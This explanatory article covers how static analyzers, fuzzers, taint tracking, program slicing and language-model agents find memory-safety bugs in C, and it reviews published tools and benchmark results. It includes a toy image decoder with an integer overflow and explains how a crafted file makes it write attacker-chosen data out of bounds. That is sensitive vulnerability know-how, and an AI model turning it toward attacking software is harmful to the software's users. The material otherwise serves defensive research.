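# How language-model agents and static analysis find unknown memory-safety bugs in large C codebases

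## Memory errors in C and the tools that look for them

A memory-safety bug is an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Nearly all such bugs occur in C and C++, the languages in which most operating systems, browsers and libraries that decode images and documents are written. According to figures cited in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025), memory errors cause more than 70% of the reported vulnerabilities (security flaws) in the Chrome browser and in Android, iOS and macOS.

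Programmers have long used automated tools to look for these bugs. Static analysis examines code without running it, and fuzzing runs a program on very many generated inputs to see which ones crash it. According to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the US standards agency NIST, human experts still had to decide which suspected bugs were real, prove it and repair the code. Language models have taken over a growing part of that work since 2024, when Google's Big Sleep reported its first bugs in real software. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Severe bugs that had been in widely used code for a decade or more were discovered several times more often than before.

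Many of the new systems still use the older tools. Static analysis selects code for the model to read, the model looks for bugs in it, and running the program tests whether a suspected bug is real.

### Why C permits memory errors

A C program requests a block of memory by size, receives the block's address (a pointer), and accesses bytes in the block by adding an offset to that address. The pointer does not record the block's length, and the compiled program does not check that the offset falls within the block. If the block has 100 bytes and the program tries to write to byte 150, it may overwrite another variable or the memory allocator's bookkeeping, or it may crash because there is no usable memory at that address.

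A program can also access memory at the wrong time. After it releases a block by calling `free`, every copy of the block's address remains, and nothing stops the program from using one. Many newer languages rule out such accesses by design. C relies on programmers to avoid them, in exchange for speed and close control of the machine.

An out-of-bounds read takes data from before the start or past the end of a block of memory, and can leak secrets stored nearby. An out-of-bounds write puts data there, corrupting whatever the program had stored. In a use after free, the program reads or writes a block it has already freed, which the allocator may have reassigned to another part of the program. An uninitialized read uses memory before the program has set its value, so it returns whatever was left there from earlier use.

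Integer overflow occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the variable that should hold it. An unsigned 32-bit integer, for example, has a maximum of 4,294,967,295, and adding one to that gives zero. The overflow does not itself access invalid memory, but it can cause a memory error if the program then uses the wrong number as a size or an index.

### A toy image decoder

For example, an image decoder might read a picture's dimensions from a file, calculate how many bytes the pixels need at 4 bytes each, allocate that much memory and copy the picture in row by row.

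```c
uint32_t width  = read_u32(file);
uint32_t height = read_u32(file);
uint32_t gamma  = read_u32(file);      /* brightness setting */
uint32_t size   = width * height * 4;
uint8_t *pixels = malloc(size);
for (uint32_t row = 0; row < height; row++)
    read_row(file, pixels + (size_t)row * width * 4, width * 4);
```

If the file gives a width of 65,536 and a height of 16,385, the picture needs 65,536 × 16,385 × 4 = 4,295,229,440 bytes. A 32-bit variable keeps only the remainder after division by 2³² (4,294,967,296), which is 262,144. So `malloc` returns a block of 262,144 bytes, exactly enough for one row. The second row starts just past the end of the block, so it and every later row are written out of bounds, with contents chosen by whoever made the file.

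Each line looks reasonable alone. The mistake is in the multiplication, the damage happens in the loop, and the width and height that cause it are read from the picture file at the start of the code. In a real library, these three steps may be in three different source files. One added check that rejects any picture wider or taller than 10,000 pixels would fix the bug, because the product could then never exceed 400 million and the remaining lines would be safe unchanged. A tool that cannot take account of this check will report the same result for the broken and repaired decoders.

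### Static analysis and its misses

The simplest static analyzers match patterns in the text of the code. Flawfinder looks for calls to functions known to be risky, such as `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking that there is room for it. More complex tools, such as GitHub's CodeQL and Meta's Infer, first build a model of the program, including the order in which statements run and how values move between them, and then search the model for dangerous combinations. All of these tools can examine code that no test has run. But because they have to approximate what happens in runs they never observe, they also produce false positives, which are reports of bugs that don't exist.

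Missed bugs are at least as serious. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analyzers on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The best tool missed 47% under the most lenient scoring, which counted any warning in an affected function as a hit. It missed 80% under the strictest, which required a warning of the right class in every affected function. Combining tools lowered the range to 30% to 69%, but flagged a further 15% of all functions. In earlier tests, analyzers had often detected around 80% of artificial bugs, so real bugs are evidently much harder to detect.

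One of those 192 vulnerabilities, now fixed, resembles the toy decoder. A function in libxml2, a library for reading XML documents, adds one to the length of a string. If the sum overflows, the function allocates too little memory and copies the string past the end of the buffer. None of the six analyzers flagged the addition, but Flawfinder and CodeQL warned about the later copy. Lipp and colleagues count those warnings as correctly identifying where the damage appears. A maintainer might find Flawfinder's warning less useful, because the tool also flags safe uses of `strcpy`.

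In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) ran five analyzers on 815 code changes that had contributed to vulnerabilities in 92 projects. The best single tool gave a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, and no tool did so for 22%. At least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability.

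Loose scoring can overstate how many bugs analyzers find. Hassler and colleagues ran five analyzers on 112 bugs from Magma, a collection of known bugs that researchers put back into newer versions of real programs. The tools produced about 44,000 reports. Under automatic matching by function and type of weakness, 40 bugs counted as found. Two researchers then read the 424 reports in the relevant functions and judged whether a code reviewer could recognize the bug from the report. Only 12 bugs met this standard, 8 of them through CodeQL's reports.

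Those results date from 2022 to 2025 and cover even older versions of the tools. Newer releases warn more often, but their warnings don't appear to be more reliable. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, collected 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half vulnerable and half taken after a fix. CodeQL's 2021 release flagged 7.1% of the vulnerable snapshots and 7.5% of the fixed ones. The 2026 release flagged 20.7% and 21.3%, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

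The scoring in that study is coarse because any security warning in a changed file counts. Most of a file stays the same when someone fixes a bug, so an unrelated warning counts both before and after the fix. The figures are good evidence that a warning alone is a poor indicator of whether a particular bug is present, but weaker evidence about what CodeQL could do with a query written for one specific mistake. Narrow coverage is probably part of the problem too. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analyzers and found that most target a limited set of weaknesses.

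### Fuzzing, sanitizers and their misses

A typical fuzzer starts from sample inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on each variant. Most current fuzzers also record which code each input runs, and keep the variants that reach new code as starting points for further changes. A library cannot run on its own, so someone has to write a test harness, a small program that passes each input to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. Every crash comes with the input that caused it, so false positives are rare. But a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code that its inputs never reach, or one that is absent from the build it runs. Hassler and colleagues describe an overflow in PHP that exists only on 32-bit machines. Their fuzzers all ran on 64-bit machines, and none of them triggered it.

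Many invalid memory accesses do no visible harm when they happen, so watching for crashes misses them. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report memory errors or undefined behavior (operations to which the C standard gives no meaning) while the program runs. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three: AddressSanitizer, which catches out-of-bounds accesses and uses after free; MemorySanitizer, which catches uninitialized reads; and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which catches errors such as signed integer overflow. On the toy decoder, AddressSanitizer would report the write at the start of the second row. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer would not report the multiplication by default, because the C standard specifies that unsigned numbers wrap when they overflow. A sanitizer can report a bug only when some input triggers it during a run.

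Fuzzers often reach faulty code without finding an input that triggers the bug. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) distinguish reaching a bug, which means executing the faulty code, from triggering it, which also requires values that meet the condition for the fault. They ran seven fuzzers for 24 hours, ten times each. Together the fuzzers reached 74 of 118 bugs and triggered 43, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. One bug in the cryptography library OpenSSL took ten seconds to reach and up to 20 hours, on average, to trigger.

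The fuzzers missed 75 of the 118 bugs, but this count may understate their ability, because for more than half of the bugs nobody had an input showing that the bug could be triggered. The fuzzers triggered 43 of the 54 bugs that had such an input. This second figure overstates their ability, because the team had itself used fuzzing to produce inputs where the bug reports supplied none.

Fuzzers have difficulty finding bugs that require an exact input value, such as a division by zero in libpng, a library for PNG images. The code multiplies the image's width by several small factors and then divides by the result. For one common kind of image, exactly one width makes that result wrap to zero. A person can find this width by solving an equation, but a fuzzer that picks its four bytes at random has about one chance in four billion at each attempt. Four of the seven fuzzers tested never triggered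 the bug.

Newer versions of the fuzzers have not found many more bugs. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24-hour runs of three fuzzers on an updated collection reached 77 of 127 bugs and triggered 43. The fuzzer AFL++ triggered 40 of those 43.

Using both fuzzers and static analyzers helps, but many bugs still escape. Hassler and colleagues tested 13 fuzzers, with 48 hours per run, on the same 112 bugs they had used to test the analyzers. Together the fuzzers found 43, and they did poorly on calculation errors, the category that includes the toy decoder's overflow. By automatic matching, fuzzers and analyzers both found only 10 of the bugs. The manual count for the analyzers was 12, so at least 57 of the 112 bugs escaped every tool. Hou and colleagues cite the Magma results, along with the studies by Lipp and Charoenwet, to argue that language-model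 reasoning can add to the older methods.

### Agents, and why a repository does not fit in one prompt

A language model can read the toy decoder as a human reviewer would and point out the overflow without a rule written for it. It can also report an overflow that is not there. Without tools, it has only the text it is given. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, using the results to choose each next step. For example, it might search for every call to `malloc`, open one of the files, and look up where a size comes from. Lbath and colleagues use the word "agent" only for systems that plan and run the task themselves, rather than carry out steps a human has specified.

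An alternative is to give a model the whole codebase and ask it to find the bugs. Models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and each model can take in only a limited number at once. GGML, a library for the tensor arithmetic that AI models run on, has 1,151 files, 8,667 functions and about 246,000 lines. At roughly 10 tokens a line, that is about 2.5 million tokens. Lekssays (2026), in *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis*, says it would require "hundreds of millions of tokens". That is far too high, because even 100 million tokens would average about 400 per line.

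The corrected figure is still an obstacle. A model with a limit of one million tokens would have to read GGML in three parts, and it could miss a bug whose cause is in one part and whose damage is in another. The video library FFmpeg, at 413,000 lines in the version that Lipp and colleagues tested, comes to about 4 million tokens.

A small library such as LibTIFF, which reads and writes TIFF images, would fit in the context window. It had 19,500 lines in the same study, or about 200,000 tokens. Sending all of it still has drawbacks. The few relevant lines would be mixed with thousands of irrelevant ones, the tokens cost money, and Lekssays argues that very long inputs degrade a model's reasoning.

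Anyone who builds such a system must therefore decide where to look in a library with 8,667 functions and what code to show the model. The toy decoder's copying loop, for example, looks harmless without the multiplication and the header fields that feed it. The builder must also decide how the system will check the bugs that the model reports without relying on the model's own judgment.

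## Taint tracking: following untrusted data to dangerous operations

The toy decoder goes wrong because numbers from the file determine how much memory it allocates and how much it writes. Taint tracking is a kind of static analysis that searches for such connections. It marks data from outside the program as tainted, carries the mark through assignments, calculations and function calls, and reports each dangerous operation that tainted data can influence. A model can then read the code that connects the outside data to each reported operation, instead of the whole library.

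### Sources, sinks and checks

A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program, such as a call that reads from a file. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if untrusted data controls it, such as a memory copy whose length comes from the file. Some code makes tainted data safe, for example by rejecting numbers above a limit, and the analysis should then stop treating the data as tainted. Many papers call such code a sanitizer, but it is unrelated to run-time tools such as AddressSanitizer.

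Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, define the task on a graph G = (V, E). The nodes V are the program's expressions and statements, and the edges E show where data or control can pass from one node to the next. For each class of bug, someone has to supply three sets of nodes: the sources, the sinks and the taint-removing checks. The analysis reports a source s and a sink t if G contains a path

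s = v₁, v₂, …, vₖ = t

in which no vᵢ is a taint-removing check.

### The algorithm in codebadger

The agent tools that Lekssays published as codebadger include a short taint-tracking algorithm. It works on a code property graph, which joins a program's syntax, order of execution and dependencies so that a tool can query them together. The user also supplies patterns for sources and sinks, and a maximum number of paths, M. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

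1. Find every node that matches a source pattern, such as a call to `read`.
2. Find every node that matches a sink pattern, such as a call to `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory.
3. From each source in turn, follow the dependence edges forward. A data dependence leads from a statement that sets a value to one that uses it. A control dependence leads from a condition to the statements that run only if it holds.
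4. When a path arrives at a sink, add it to the results, unless they already contain M paths.
5. Return the results.

If the patterns for the toy decoder list `read_u32` as a source and `malloc` and `read_row` as sinks, there are five direct routes from source to sink, plus some longer ones through the pointer that `malloc` returns.

| Header field | Route | What it controls at the sink |
|---|---|---|
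| `width` | multiplication, then `size` | how much `malloc` allocates |
| `height` | multiplication, then `size` | how much `malloc` allocates |
| `width` | address calculation in the loop | where `read_row` writes |
| `width` | `width * 4` | how much `read_row` writes |
| `height` | loop condition | how many times `read_row` runs |

The third field, `gamma`, reaches neither sink, so a reader can ignore it. The first two routes pass through the 32-bit multiplication that wraps, while the others carry the original numbers into the loop. No single route shows the whole bug, so a person or model has to compare them to notice that the program allocates memory for one size and writes data of another.

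### What the path cap loses

With a cap of three, the direct paths from `width` could fill the results, and the algorithm would discard both paths from `height`. Losing them does little harm in the toy decoder because the path from `width` to `malloc` already leads to the faulty multiplication.

The loss can be much worse in a real library. If a value can take either of two routes at each of 20 successive points, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, paths between one source and one sink. A cap of 1,000 would fill up with variations on that one flow, and sources later in the list would contribute nothing. When an agent used codebadger on GGML, it listed 54 memory allocations as sources and more than 300 operations as sinks, which makes more than 16,200 possible pairs, although most are probably unconnected. Lekssays explains that the cap prevents exponential growth, but does not report how many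 flows it loses. Once the cap is reached, a missing path is therefore not evidence that the code is safe.

### Why a path is not yet a bug

The 10,000-pixel limit fixes the toy decoder but leaves all five routes in place. The published algorithm still reports them because it has no step that removes taint. Codebadger has a separate tool that looks up bounds checks, but the agent must decide when to call it and whether the checks are adequate.

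Building taint removal into the analysis solves only part of the problem. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (Su, Navas and Gurfinkel, 2026) describes an analyzer for C that lets users list functions that make their arguments clean. The check in the repaired decoder is a comparison, not a call to a listed function. Whether it prevents the overflow also depends on the limit it uses. A limit of 100,000 pixels would be too high, because 100,000 × 100,000 × 4 is 40 billion, which still overflows. Taint is a yes-or-no mark, so it cannot distinguish a safe limit from an unsafe one. An analysis that removed taint at every comparison would miss the bug in a decoder with that limit.

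### Why C is difficult

To follow data through memory, an analyzer must work out which pointers are aliases, meaning they can refer to the same location. If a program stores a tainted number through one pointer and reads it through another, the analyzer loses track of the taint unless it has identified the two as aliases. If it assumes too many aliases, taint spreads to data that no outsider can influence.

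Su and colleagues give an example of a structure, a block of memory divided into named fields, that holds a serial number, two sizes and, at the end, a buffer of variable length. User input affects the sizes and the buffer but not the serial number. The program writes to the buffer at an index that the analysis cannot predict, so older methods treat the whole structure as one location. The taint on a size then spreads to the serial number, and the tool gives a false warning when the program logs the serial number. The new analysis represents the buffer as a range of positions from byte 12 onward, which keeps the first 12 bytes separate.

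This refinement reduced the warnings on 197 C programs by 3.9%, from 457 to 439, and increased running time by 0.8%. It made no difference on the 109 programs from coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands. Few of the operations the tool checked involved this kind of structure, so most false warnings must have other causes.

Data on the heap, the memory that `malloc` allocates, is also hard to mark as clean again. In the analysis of Su and colleagues, one abstract location can stand for many blocks that the program allocates at the same line. Checking a value in one block doesn't check the values in the others, so the tool removes the taint only if the location represents a single block. LibTIFF keeps an image's width in a structure on the heap, so the width could stay tainted even after the program has checked it.

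The same LibTIFF structure holds a function pointer, the address of the routine that will convert the pixels. The program chooses this routine while it runs. An analyzer must either follow the data into every routine the pointer could refer to, which adds flows that never happen, or leave some routines out and risk missing a real flow.

Tools handle these difficulties differently, which affects their results. Su and colleagues compared their analyzer with PhASAR, using nearly the same lists of sources and sinks. On the 155 programs that both tools could finish analyzing, their results differed for 92 sinks, partly because PhASAR did not treat the sum of a tainted and an untainted number as tainted. If it handles multiplication the same way, it would stop tracking the taint in the toy decoder at the point where the overflow occurs.

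However well an analyzer models memory, it also needs the right list of function names. The toy decoder reads its header with `read_u32` and fills the picture with `read_row`, neither of which is in the standard C library. Real projects also use their own functions. The library libxml2 allocates memory with `xmlMalloc`, and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP copies certificates with `freerdp_certificate_clone`, which allocates memory several calls further down. An analyzer could follow each of these functions to the standard call inside, but most tools save time by relying on ready-made summaries, which don't cover a project's own functions.

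### Models that name the sources and sinks

A language model can often infer what a function does from its name, documentation and code. IRIS uses this ability to list sources and sinks. CodeQL first collects the outside library functions that a project calls and the project's own public functions. A model then labels which of them are sources or sinks for one class of vulnerability. CodeQL searches for paths from the sources to the sinks, and the model reads code from each path and judges whether the vulnerability is real. The model does not label taint-removing checks, because Li and colleagues expected these to vary little for the classes they studied.

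IRIS was tested only on Java, using a benchmark of 120 known vulnerabilities in projects that average 300,000 lines. The vulnerabilities are path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and code injection, and none is a memory error. IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of them, while CodeQL with its own lists of sources and sinks found 27. The full improvement required GPT-4's labels for both sources and sinks. GPT-4's sources with CodeQL's sinks found 36, and CodeQL's sources with GPT-4's sinks found 24.

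On average, 85% of the paths that IRIS reported for a project did not lead to the known vulnerability, compared with 90% for CodeQL. Those figures overstate the errors, since a path to some other real vulnerability also counts as false. When Li and colleagues read 50 of the IRIS reports, they judged 46% to be false, but they accepted any report that showed a "potential" opening for attack. The count of 55 is generous too, because a path counted as a detection if it passed through code that the fix had changed. Hassler and colleagues' manual review of C analyzers showed how much a stricter standard can lower such a count.

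With a much smaller model, DeepSeekCoder 7B, IRIS found 52 of the vulnerabilities, almost as many as with GPT-4, but 95% of the paths it reported were false by the automatic measure. Labeling too many functions barely reduces the number of bugs found, as long as something else can remove the extra reports. IRIS also found four previously unknown vulnerabilities that CodeQL alone missed in current versions of 30 Java projects.

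### Checking the labels in C: memory leaks

The best evidence that such labels help with C comes from memory leaks, which occur when a program never frees a block it no longer needs. A leak is not a memory-safety bug in the sense used so far, because it does not let a program access memory it should not. But finding leaks, like finding uses after free, requires identifying which of the project's functions allocate memory and which free it.

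*Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents MemHint, a system that is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network's judgment with formal reasoning. The formal part is Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

MemHint gives a model the code of each function and of up to five functions it calls, and asks whether the function allocates memory, frees memory or does neither. Z3 then checks that some possible path through the function performs the claimed operation. This check matters because an analyzer that wrongly treats a function as freeing memory will miss leaks. CodeQL and Infer run with the labels that pass. Z3 discards their warnings about impossible paths, and a stronger model reviews the rest.

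The test covered seven projects with 3.4 million lines of code, including OpenSSL, FFmpeg and the text editor Vim. People inspected the final warnings.

| | CodeQL with labels | Infer with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Initial warnings | 4,595 | 4,532 |
| Left after Z3 | 631 | 728 |
| Left after the model's review | 72 | 64 |
| Real leaks | 42 | 31 |

Some leaks appear in both columns, and the total is 52, of which the projects have confirmed or fixed 49. Without the labels, CodeQL found 19 and Infer 3. MemHint also uses extra CodeQL queries, but CodeQL still found only 19 leaks with those queries and no labels, so the gain depended on the labels. The models cost about $1.70 per leak. Between 42% and 52% of the final warnings were still false, which is manageable with only 136 to read.

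Checking the model's labels with Z3 is more important than their reported precision suggests. Z3 rejected nearly two-thirds of the 14,679 labels, leaving 5,262, although Huang and colleagues report 91% precision, meaning that 91% of the functions the model picked out really managed memory. Their figure is higher partly because they counted a label as correct even if the function's call to `free` could never run. It is also higher because half of the functions in their sample managed memory, and such functions are much rarer in real code. The model wrongly picked out about 10% of the ordinary functions in the sample, and at that rate roughly half of its 14,679 labels would be wrong.

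### Proving a model's summary of a function

Unlike a label, which gives only a function's role, a taint-flow summary lists which of the function's inputs can influence which of its outputs. The analyzer can then use the summary and skip the function's body. A summary is sound if it includes every possible flow. If it omits one, the analyzer may miss a bug without warning.

Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, have a model guess the summary and a conventional algorithm try to prove it. Their example, in the language Go, is a function that receives a web request and a logger and returns an error message. The model's summary is that data may flow from the request to the logger. There are four conceivable flows in all, so the algorithm must rule out the other three:

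- from the request to the returned message
- from the logger to the returned message
- from the logger to the request

The first two are impossible because the function returns only fixed messages or nothing. For the third, the algorithm determines what would have to be true of the functions called inside, then checks those the same way. This is usually quicker than tracing all the data, because a simple fact such as "nothing modifies the request" can be enough to answer the question.

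The team tested 97 summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six Go projects. These summaries covered 2,535 functions because Go programs can choose between several versions of a function while running, much as C programs do with function pointers. The algorithm proved the summaries sound for 93% of these functions. It could not prove them sound for 5%, and for the other 2% the proof succeeded but the code used language features that the proof does not cover.

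The 93% is less impressive than it looks because, for more than 2,000 of the functions, the model's summary was that every input may flow to every output, which is sound for any function. Stronger evidence is that using the summaries added no false positives, so the model apparently gave this vague answer only where it did no harm. The summaries also saved time. Ordinary taint tracking exceeded a 30-minute limit on three of the projects, while checking the summaries and then tracking taint took less than four minutes on each. Writing the summaries took up to 12 more minutes, but they only have to be written once.

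The same guarantee would be hard to obtain for C because the proofs assume that a function performs no unsafe memory operations. Kishor and colleagues point out that code which adds an arbitrary offset to an address could reach almost any object in the program, so even the vaguest summary may be wrong. C programs constantly add offsets to addresses, and assuming that the results always stay within bounds would exclude the bugs the analysis is meant to find.

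### Models that write the whole checker

Models can also write the analysis itself. *Less Is More* (2026) contrasts IRIS, where the model supplies only labels, with QLCoder, where an agent writes complete CodeQL queries. QLCoder succeeded on 53% of the same Java benchmark, compared with 46% for IRIS, but these figures come from separate studies. Letting the agent compile and run its queries without limit made the results worse, because it did so too often.

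For C, the main example is *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which uses past bug fixes in the Linux kernel. Given a patch that fixed a bug, a language model describes the mistake, plans how to detect it, and writes a checker as a small extension to the Clang Static Analyzer. The analyzer follows possible paths through the code, using symbols in place of actual values.

One patch concerned `devm_kzalloc`, a kernel function that allocates memory and returns a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) if it fails. The programmer had forgotten to check for a null pointer. KNighter's checker marks each pointer from `devm_kzalloc` as unchecked, removes the mark when the code checks it, and warns if the program uses a pointer that is still marked. This is much like taint tracking with one source and one kind of check that removes taint. `devm_kzalloc` appears more than 7,000 times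 in the kernel, and Yang and colleagues argue that running a checker on all of these uses is far cheaper than having a model read each one.

KNighter accepts a checker only if the checker gives more warnings on the code before the patch than after it. This requirement is valuable because CodeQL's general warnings did not distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code in Tang and colleagues' study. The accepted checkers then scan the whole kernel, while a model sorts samples of their warnings and revises any checker that produces too many false ones. For instance, the checker for `devm_kzalloc` at first failed to recognize a test inside `unlikely()`, which is only a hint to the compiler.

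From 61 patches, KNighter produced 39 checkers that passed the before-and-after test, at an average of $0.24 per patch. It accepted 37 of them for use, after revising 11. Sixteen of the 37 found nothing. The other 21 produced 90 reports that the model classified as real bugs, but Yang and colleagues found that 29 of these (32%) were false. In 18 of the 29, the checker looked for the right pattern but mishandled a condition, for example by ignoring an earlier test of the pointer.

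The system's checkers, including those from another 100 patches for null-pointer bugs, found 92 new bugs in the kernel. Developers have confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 30 have entries in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Smatch, an analyzer that experts wrote for the kernel, detected none of them.

However, 54 of the 92 were null-pointer bugs, which usually crash a program rather than corrupt its memory, and 16 were integer overflows. Only eight were out-of-bounds accesses, buffer overflows, use-after-free bugs or uses of uninitialized data. The extra null-pointer patches account for part of this imbalance. Yang and colleagues also report that KNighter has difficulty with buffer overflows, because static analysis often cannot determine a buffer's size. They report the same difficulty with use-after-free bugs, which depend on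 the order of events across several functions.

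## Slicing and reachability: choosing which code the model sees

A taint path can leave out the check that makes a dangerous operation safe, and so can the function that contains the operation. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that many real vulnerabilities depend on code outside the function, and that adding surrounding code indiscriminately does not solve the problem. Slicing collects the statements that can affect a suspicious operation, wherever they are. Reachability analysis discards whole functions that outside data apparently cannot reach.

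### Backward slices

A backward slice is the set of statements that can affect one chosen statement, called the criterion. Mark Weiser gave the first formal definition, and programmers have since used slices for debugging and testing. *CausalRepair* (2026) describes a revival of slicing to shorten the input to language models.

The algorithm that Lekssays published with codebadger keeps a worklist of statements whose dependences it has yet to examine:

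1. Put the criterion in the slice and on the worklist.
2. Take a statement off the worklist.
3. Find the statements that set the values it uses, and the conditions that decide whether it runs.
4. Add any that are new to both the slice and the worklist.
5. Go back to step 2 until the worklist is empty, then print the slice as source code.

The printed pseudocode adds statements to the slice before testing which ones are new. Written that way, it would stop after one round, so the order above is presumably intended.

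With the call to `read_row` as the criterion, the toy decoder takes six rounds:

| Statement examined | New statements |
|---|---|
| call to `read_row` | the loop, `pixels`, `width` |
| the loop | `height` |
| `pixels` | `size` |
| `width` | none |
| `height` | none |
| `size` | none, because `width` and `height` are already in the slice |

Six of the seven lines remain:

```c
uint32_t width  = read_u32(file);
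uint32_t height = read_u32(file);
uint32_t size   = width * height * 4;
uint8_t *pixels = malloc(size);
for (uint32_t row = 0; row < height; row++)
    read_row(file, pixels + (size_t)row * width * 4, width * 4);
```

Slicing removes only `gamma` here, and even that is debatable. Reading `gamma` advances the file position by four bytes, which changes the data that `read_row` gets later, so a slicer that tracks the file position would keep the line. Slicing removes more from real decoders, which may read dozens of fields unrelated to the copy.

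The choice of criterion affects which code the slice includes. A backward slice from `malloc` would omit the loop, because the loop runs later and cannot affect the allocation. The reader would see the overflow in the multiplication but not the damage it causes. A forward slice from `malloc`, which collects the statements that the criterion can affect, would include the loop.

If a programmer adds the 10,000-pixel check, the slice from `read_row` includes it, because the check decides whether the later lines run. The broken and repaired decoders therefore produce different slices, even though their taint routes are the same. Many real fixes also leave the vulnerable statements unchanged. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) marked the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions, and in 113 of the functions the fix changed none of those statements. Fifty-eight fixes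 only inserted code, typically a check.

### Code property graphs

A slicer needs a model of the program from which to read these dependences. Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced the code property graph in 2014. It combines three older structures:

- The syntax tree breaks each statement into its parts. In the toy decoder, the line that sets `size` becomes an assignment with a multiplication on its right-hand side.
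- The control-flow graph connects each statement to those that can run next, including the jump from the end of a loop back to its start.
- The program dependence graph holds the data and control dependences that the slicing algorithm follows.

The three share their nodes, so one query can use them all. For the toy decoder, a query could find a multiplication in the syntax tree, follow data dependences from it to an allocation size, and use the control flow to look for an earlier comparison. Joern, an open-source tool, builds these graphs and has its own query language, CPGQL.

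The standard graph omits some dependences. *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM* (2024) extends Joern's version with more relationships between calls, structures and variables. Bugs that depend on timing, such as two threads changing the same data at once, are hard to express in any graph of this kind.

A slice across a whole program can also be too long for a model. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) handles this when preparing training data from known bugs by starting with a slice around the function that the fix changed. It then asks a model which other functions to include and expands the slice to cover them.

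### LLMxCPG: a model that writes the queries

Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, use two language models that they fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a particular task. One writes Joern queries, and the other reads the resulting slice and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. The system builds a slice in three steps:

1. The first model reads the code and writes a query that finds paths from a source to a sink.
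2. Joern adds the variables that appear on the same lines as a path.
3. Joern slices backward from the path and those variables.

A fixed bug in the file server Pure-FTPd shows why the path alone is not enough. A function compared two strings using the length of only one. The path follows that length but omits the definition of the other string, so a reader cannot tell whether the comparison runs past that string's end.

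LLMxCPG shortens an 85-line function from a Linux wireless driver to 18 lines. The slice keeps both a check that a frame's length fits in the buffer and a later call that uses the length plus an offset. The check did not include the offset, and the fix changed only that check.

General-purpose models were poor at writing the queries. On 1,278 test samples, DeepSeek-v3 produced 132 valid queries, and the query model produced 19 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, all of its queries were valid, though this means only that they ran without errors.

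| Test set | Code removed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI (generated programs) | 79% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PrimeVul (real functions) | 68% | 73% | 100% | 45% |
| SVEN (real functions) | 70% | 60% | 56% | 95% |
| ReposVul (real files) | 91% | 63% | 54% | 70% |
| Vulnerabilities published in 2025 | not reported | 60% | 59% | 64% |

The common claim that slicing removes up to 90% of the code comes from the 91% reduction, which was measured on samples averaging 659 lines. A reduction of that size would leave about 60 lines. However, the query model must first read the whole sample, and Lekssays and Mouhcine's team trained it on inputs of at most 32,000 tokens. LLMxCPG therefore shortens the second model's input, but something else must first pick the file from a large repository.

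About half of the samples in each set are vulnerable, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. On PrimeVul, the system found 18 of 40 vulnerable functions and raised no false alarms. On SVEN, it found nearly all the vulnerable functions but also flagged about three-quarters of the safe ones. The ReposVul figures are inconsistent, because the reported precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 55% on a balanced set, not 63%. The team also chose a separate cutoff for each test set, using 20 labeled examples, so anyone who wanted similar results on new code would need labeled examples from it.

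Slicing appeared to help a lot. The classifier's accuracy fell to 68% on FormAI, 49% on PrimeVul and 51% on SVEN when it received the full code instead of slices. But the team had trained it on slices, so unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop. Training another classifier on full functions would allow a fairer comparison.

Three security experts examined 50 of the queries, half of which had led to wrong verdicts, to see what the slices had missed. Ten of those 25 queries targeted the wrong class of bug, eight targeted the right class but missed essential context, and seven were correct despite the wrong verdicts. The classifier cannot retrieve lines missing from a slice. Of the 25 queries that led to correct verdicts, six did not properly capture the bug's pattern.

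LLMxCPG's slices also omit comments, so a note that callers must check a length would be lost. If the graph misses an alias or the target of a function pointer, the slice leaves out the affected code without warning.

The scores are weak evidence of how well the tools find new bugs. QCRI's *Vulnerability Analysis with Large Language Models*, the team's project page, lists three vulnerabilities in libxml2 and PHP but doesn't specify which of the team's tools found them.

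Newer models can do without slices, at least when they are told which function to examine. Pinzger and colleagues gave agents a function and plain tools for searching and reading files. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the system correctly classified both the vulnerable and the fixed version in 42% of 200 pairs from PrimeVul. It flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions, but also 54% of the fixed ones. The agents could look up any code, so many of their errors probably came from misjudging the code. LLMxCPG's PrimeVul result is not directly comparable because it covers only 80 functions and a narrower range of bugs.

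Slicing can still save money. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses it to reduce the number of tokens that models read when they classify static-analysis warnings.

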